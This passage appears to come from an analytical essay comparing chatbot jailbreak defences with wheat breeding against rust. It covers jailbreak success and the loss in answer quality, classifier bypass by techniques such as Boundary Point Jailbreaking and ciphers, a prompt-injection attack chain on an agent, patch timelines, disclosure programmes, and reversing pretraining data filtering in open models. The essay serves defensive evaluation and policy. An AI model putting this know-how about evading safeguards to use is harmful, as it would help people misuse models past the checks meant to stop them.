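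Alotaibi and Ahmed's experience suggests that testers should try every layer on the same prompts, and also test the chatbot with no safeguards. Two of their filters appeared perfectly correlated only because neither had blocked any of the 800 prompts. Testers should also repeat the search and use more than one kind of attack. On Llama 2, a third run overturned a conclusion that the first two seemed to support.

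Confirming a failure rate of one in a million would take about three million random attacks. If none of n random attacks gets through, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. A developer whose safeguards have withstood 3,000 random attacks can therefore claim only a failure rate below one in 1,000 for attacks of that kind, even if multiplying the layers' separate rates gives one in a million. Butler and Finelli raised the same problem at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They argued that experiments can't justify assuming independence when failures have to be extremely rare, and that the other arguments for it aren't strong enough to take it for granted.

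## Does adapting cost the attacker, and who adapts faster?

Selkirk wheat stayed healthy even after some rust strains could overcome all its resistance genes, apparently because those strains were less fit. A chatbot's safeguards might likewise stay useful after someone has broken them, if the method used to break them is burdensome enough. The attacker may have to spend money and computing time, accept worse answers, and risk losing the account.

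Lower fitness hurts a virulent strain because it competes with ordinary rust on plants that both can infect. Attackers don't compete with each other this way, so a jailbreak that makes the answers a third worse is still worth using if the attacker has nothing better.

Instead of jailbreaking a closed model, an attacker can often use one that anyone can download. The AI Security Institute found in 2026 that recent open models did about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. If a jailbreak lowers a leading closed model's performance by more than this gap, the attacker might as well use the open model. The loss of quality then denies the attacker only the abilities that the open model lacks.

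### How much worse are jailbroken answers?

Researchers call this loss of quality the "jailbreak tax". It is hard to measure on questions about weapons, because only an expert can tell a good answer from a bad one. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *The Jailbreak Tax* by making models treat harmless questions as forbidden. They instructed or trained Llama models to refuse maths or biology questions. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they reworded school maths problems to be about bombs instead of apples. They then jailbroke the models and compared their answers with the ones given when nothing made the models refuse. If a model gets 90 per cent right normally and 45 per cent when jailbroken, the tax is 50 per cent. Refusals don't count, so the tax measures only the quality of the answers an attacker gets.

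Across eight kinds of attack, the tax ranged from almost nothing to 92 per cent of the model's accuracy. One of the attacks with the highest tax used a second language model to keep rewriting the prompt. It cut Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy on school maths from 94 per cent to about 8 per cent, a tax of about 91 per cent. But attacks that succeeded equally often could have very different taxes, so an attacker could look for one with a low tax. Nikolić and colleagues also found that the tax was no lower for larger models.

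A year later, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, reported that more capable models do lose less accuracy when jailbroken. They tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using five sets of biology and other science questions. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost 33.1 per cent of its accuracy on average, while Opus 4.6 at maximum reasoning lost 7.7 per cent. On four of the five sets, a jailbroken Opus 4.6 scored within a few percentage points of Opus 4.5 without a jailbreak, so the attacker lost roughly one model release's worth of capability.

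Differences in method may explain why the two results seem to conflict. Nineteen of the 28 jailbreaks hid the question in a cipher, and weaker models often failed because they couldn't decode it, a problem that goes away as models improve. But even a very capable model can't recover the original question from a bad rewrite, which may be why size didn't help in the earlier study. Zhu and colleagues also tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best score, as a determined attacker would.

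Even a small tax can matter in a long project. In the 20-step example, a person with full answers completes each step 95 per cent of the time. If the tax reduces that chance in proportion, and one failure ruins the project, the results are:

| Jailbreak tax | Chance of completing one step | Chance of completing all 20 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 36% |
| 2% | 93% | 24% |
| 7.7% (Opus 4.6, average jailbreak) | 88% | 7% |
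| 33.1% (Haiku 4.5, average jailbreak) | 64% | 0.01% |

But an attacker would choose a better jailbreak than the average one. The 2 per cent row shows the accuracy Opus 4.6 lost under Boundary Point Jailbreaking, the automated technique that the AI Security Institute announced in February 2026. It puts a machine-made string in front of the question and leaves the question unchanged. On the three models that Anthropic protects with its classifiers, the technique got past the classifiers 92 to 100 per cent of the time and reduced the model's accuracy by less than 5 per cent. Complicated ciphers could also get past the classifiers, but they reduced accuracy by about a third. Making the string better at fooling the classifier didn't make the answers any worse, so this technique has no equivalent of the link between virulence and poor growth that may have protected Selkirk.

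The tax was larger on questions that needed more reasoning. In a preliminary test where the model acted as an agent, some of the jailbreaks cut its performance by 40 per cent on average. The tax may therefore continue to give some protection on long, difficult tasks for a while. All the models came from one company, the questions were harmless stand-ins, and most of the 28 jailbreaks can't beat current classifiers. Zhu and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, still advise developers not to rely on the tax when arguing that a model is safe. They had little commercial reason to exaggerate how well jailbreaks work on their own company's products.

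### Which costs fall as models improve?

Adapting an attack now reduces the quality of the model's answers less than it used to, at least when the attack uses a cipher. It probably also takes less skilled labour, because a model can do part of the search for flaws. When the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) looked for flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent in July 2025, its team used ChatGPT Agent to help find them.

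The money and computing needed to adapt could be a large burden on the attacker or a small one. Better filters seem to require longer searches (FAR.AI's figure for the strongest models is $14,000), but a successful search can produce many attacks. Zhu and colleagues got 135 different strings from a single run of Boundary Point Jailbreaking. If that run had cost $14,000, each string would have cost about $104, and anyone who copied one would have paid nothing.

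An attacker's risk of detection depends more on the developer than on the model. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes how UK AISI spent several months attacking the company's safeguards against biological misuse. Towards the end, finding a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and triggered many moderation flags. OpenAI had turned off account bans for these tests, and it expects that it would eventually have banned a real attacker's account.

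Attackers run nearly all of that risk while searching for a jailbreak. A finished jailbreak may set off no flags, and someone who buys one or practises on a downloaded model avoids most of the risk. Banning accounts therefore mainly hinders the search, unlike a fitness cost, which is a disadvantage whenever the adaptation is used.

### What happens to an attack that nobody is using

Withdrawing a resistance gene can reduce virulence against it. Suppose 90 per cent of the rust in a region can overcome a gene, farmers stop growing it, and virulence costs the rust a fraction c of its offspring in each generation. The ratio of virulent to ordinary rust starts at 9 to 1 and shrinks by a factor of 1 − c per generation. With a cost of 10 per cent, it falls to about 1.1 to 1 after 20 generations. The table gives the share of the rust that is still virulent:

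| Generations without the gene | No cost | Cost of 1% | Cost of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 20 | 90% | 88% | 52% |
| 50 | 90% | 84% | 4% |
| 100 | 90% | 77% | 0.02% |

Resting the gene works well in the last column and hardly at all in the others. A jailbreak saved in a file belongs in the "no cost" column if the target hasn't changed.

This determines what rotation is worth. Imagine that a developer changes its filter every month for a year and that breaking an unfamiliar filter takes an attacker 100 hours:

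| What the developer does | Attacker's total work in a year |
|---|---|
| Keeps one filter | 100 hours |
| Alternates between two filters | 200 hours |
| Uses a new filter each month, and last month's attack has an even chance of working | 650 hours |
| Uses a new filter each month, and old attacks never work | 1,200 hours |

Alternating between two filters adds 100 hours once, and from the third month onwards the attacker has both solutions. If the attacks lost their force during each rest, as costly virulence does, alternation would be as good as the last row. As it is, the gain from changing filters depends on how different each new one is from those before it. (If ten attackers share what they find, each does a tenth of the work in every row.)

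Developers can also save attacks and test each new version of a safeguard against every jailbreak they have recorded. OpenAI did something similar when it used the universal jailbreaks the institute had found to improve its monitoring.

### A decade against a day

Breeders usually need around ten years to take a new wheat variety from the first cross to farmers' fields. They have to grow several generations until the plants breed true, test them over several seasons, and produce enough seed to sell. Farmers also have to switch to the new variety. *Challenges to wheat disease resistance and current global strategies* (Singh, Hodson and colleagues) lists the rapid spread of resistant varieties, faster selection methods and real-time diagnosis of pathogens among the things that limit losses.

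AI developers can repair a safeguard far more quickly. CAISI found two new flaws in ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take over the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. The team first thought the flaws were useless to attackers, but then built an attack that combined them with a prompt injection and worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of CAISI reporting them.

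The work on biological misuse was slower and more typical of how developers improve a filter. From May to August 2025, OpenAI and the British institute met about once a week. The institute attacked, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, and the institute attacked again. The institute wrote more than a dozen detailed reports, which led OpenAI to fix software, change how it enforced its rules, and train the classifiers further.

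The best-documented emergency repair is to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which launched on 9 June 2026. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 after US lifts export controls* (2026), researchers at Amazon then reported a way past some of the model's cybersecurity safeguards, and on 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from using it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone. Access returned on 1 July, 19 days after the order, with a new classifier that Anthropic says blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of test cases. The 19 days include time spent satisfying the government, so the technical repair may have been faster.

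Ten years is nearly 200 times as long as nineteen days, but attackers also adapt faster than rust does. A defender's exposure depends on how long repairs take compared with how long each defence lasts. If a safeguard lasts B days before someone breaks it and then takes R days to repair, it is open for a fraction R/(B + R) of the time.

The tests of Anthropic's final design in January 2026 give a rough value for B. Red-teamers found one serious break in about 1,736 hours, so ten people working eight hours a day would need about 22 days per break:

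| | Time until a break | Time until repair | Share of time open |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wheat gene that lasts as long as Yr15 | 30 years | 10 years | 25% |
| Chatbot repaired in a day | 22 days | 1 day | 4% |
| Chatbot repaired in 19 days | 22 days | 19 days | 46% |
| Chatbot repaired in a day, after 60 days of unnoticed use | 22 days | 61 days | 73% |

The figure of 22 days rests on a single break, which is weak evidence, and the wheat row is unfair to breeders, who start work on replacements before the old varieties fail. The last row matters most. All the repair times above are counted from when somebody friendly reports the problem, and a malicious attacker won't report it. Cutting the repair from 19 days to one helps much less if the attack has already been in use for two months. For misuse where one success is enough, even the 4 per cent may be too much.

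### Defenders can search too

A developer can run the same automated attacks as its opponents, with better information. OpenAI gave the British institute unreleased prototypes, versions of its models without some of the safeguards, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. It also let the institute switch off particular safeguards to test the others. This access makes a staged search possible, and outside attackers may lack it. The institute used manual and automated attacks, and OpenAI reports more than 5,000 hours of testing across three campaigns.

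If a safeguard has a limited number of weaknesses, the defender can slow attackers without fixing them all. The common objection that the defender has to find every weakness and the attacker only one therefore overstates the defender's problem. Suppose a safeguard has 200 weaknesses, all equally easy to find. Fixing 180 makes the attacker's search ten times as long, while fixing one makes it half a per cent longer. Partial success is therefore useful, but only if each repair removes many weaknesses at once.

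Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) report in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that research by one of them combined simple public techniques to find tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models. Repairing these one at a time would be hopeless. But they say some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after being given a few examples, and they dispute Google's view that such problems need long-term work across several disciplines.

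Searching for jailbreaks before release has limits as well. Anthropic said that the US government, the British institute, private organisations and its own staff had attacked Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours in the weeks before launch. None of them found a universal jailbreak. The report that led to the suspension came within three days of launch. Anthropic maintains that the report concerned a narrow technique for routine defensive work, and that other companies' models could find the same software flaws without that technique. The government still considered the break serious.

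### What a patch leaves in place

Anthropic repaired Fable 5 by adding a classifier and left the model unchanged. The classifier detects prompts linked to the reported technique and passes them to an older model. Fable 5 can still do whatever the technique made it do, so someone who finds a different technique may get the same help. The 99 per cent figure measures how well the classifier stops the known attack. A fair test of the repair would measure how much effort the next attack takes.

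Each patch can also block honest users. If each patch makes the model wrongly refuse a different 0.05 per cent of ordinary requests, 20 patches make it refuse 1 per cent. This is especially awkward in security work, because defenders look for the same software flaws as attackers. Anthropic acknowledged in June that many users already found Fable 5's safeguards too broad. Breeders don't need to let any rust through, so they can make resistance as strong as they like if the crop still yields well.

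### Reports that never arrive

A quick repair depends on someone reporting the break. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 companies. Thirty-six per cent offered no way to report a security flaw, and only 18 per cent mentioned risks specific to AI.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute have both backed programmes that pay people to find ways past AI safeguards. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reports that both think such programmes could help, as reporting schemes already do for ordinary software. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that, among the leading developers, only OpenAI and Anthropic offer a clearly defined way to report jailbreaks. For chemical, biological and nuclear risks, both companies require researchers to sign agreements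 that forbid them to disclose what they find, even after it is fixed. Barton-Cooper says he emailed xAI, now called SpaceXAI, about a universal jailbreak in October 2025 and received only an automated reply.

Secrecy keeps a working jailbreak away from criminals while the developer fixes the model. But a jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on another's, and the confidentiality agreements don't clearly allow a researcher to warn the second company. Attackers can share a working jailbreak with anyone, so they may learn from each other faster than defenders do.

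The suspension of Fable 5 made cyber jailbreaks easier to report. Anthropic now lets anyone report one for that model without signing an agreement and, according to The Decoder, is setting up a team to monitor submissions around the clock. Anthropic has also published a draft scale for rating how serious a jailbreak is. The new programme doesn't pay for reports or cover biological or chemical weapons.

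### Models that nobody can repair

All of these repairs need a developer who controls the running model. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can't recall it or make them install an update, so a safeguard that fails stays broken. In the formula above, R never ends. This is worse than a failed wheat variety, which farmers want to replace.

The safeguard therefore has to be in the model from the start. One approach is to remove dangerous material from the training data so the model never learns it. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this on language models and found that the filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training meant to restore the missing knowledge. The University of Oxford (2025), which took part in the study, quoted one of the researchers as saying the models had "no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities".

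A newer result is less encouraging. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, October 2026) reports work by the AI Security Institute and others on models that learn from protein sequences. The researchers trained models of several sizes with and without a sensitive category of data. Filtering made the models worse in that category and left their other abilities largely intact, and the effect grew with model size. But further training on the missing data restored most of the lost ability with a modest amount of computing. Larger models needed more, though still not much.

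Maiwald and colleagues think filtering is harder to undo than other known safeguards for open models, but that someone with the right data and skills would also need few resources to reverse it in language models. So the two studies agree more than their conclusions suggest. Filtering can stop people who lack the data or skills, but it isn't a lasting defence against someone who has both.

### Two readings, and the records that would decide

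On a hopeful reading, attackers and developers are balanced much as rust and wheat breeders are, because both sides are intelligent. Attackers search for weaknesses faster than a fungus mutates, but developers also repair safeguards faster than breeders can produce new varieties. Developers have better access to their own systems than outsiders do when searching for weaknesses, and one update protects every user of a hosted model. The British institute judged that OpenAI's safeguards became substantially stronger over a few months of attack and repair.

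The other reading is that intelligence favours the attacker, who needs only one success. The best jailbreaks now barely reduce the quality of the model's answers, a saved attack doesn't weaken over time, and even a fast developer can't respond to an attack until someone notices it. Passing a strong test offers limited reassurance. GPT-5.6 Sol withstood everything FAR.AI tried, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention a universal jailbreak that got it to help with cyberattacks.

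For open models the pessimistic reading is right, since only the attacker can keep adapting. For hosted models the answer depends on how long breaks go unnoticed and whether each repair makes the next break harder. The published cases aren't enough to settle either question, because they mostly describe flaws that friendly testers found and companies chose to discuss. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent body to publish how often people jailbreak each model, how serious the jailbreaks are and how long the fixes take. To settle both questions, it would also need to publish when signs of each attack first appeared in the company's logs and how much effort it took to break the repaired version.

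| Pattern in the records | Reading it supports |
|---|---|
| Breaks take 10 hours, then 40, then 200, and companies notice each within days | Defenders are gaining |
| Companies repair each break in a day, but the next always takes about 10 hours | Patches stop particular attacks and leave the weakness |
| Logs show misuse months before the first report | Faster repairs would make little difference |

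Testers would need similar skills, tools and access each time. Otherwise, a longer search might only reflect a weaker team. Companies hold most of these records, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that fear of lawsuits gives the companies a reason not to keep them.
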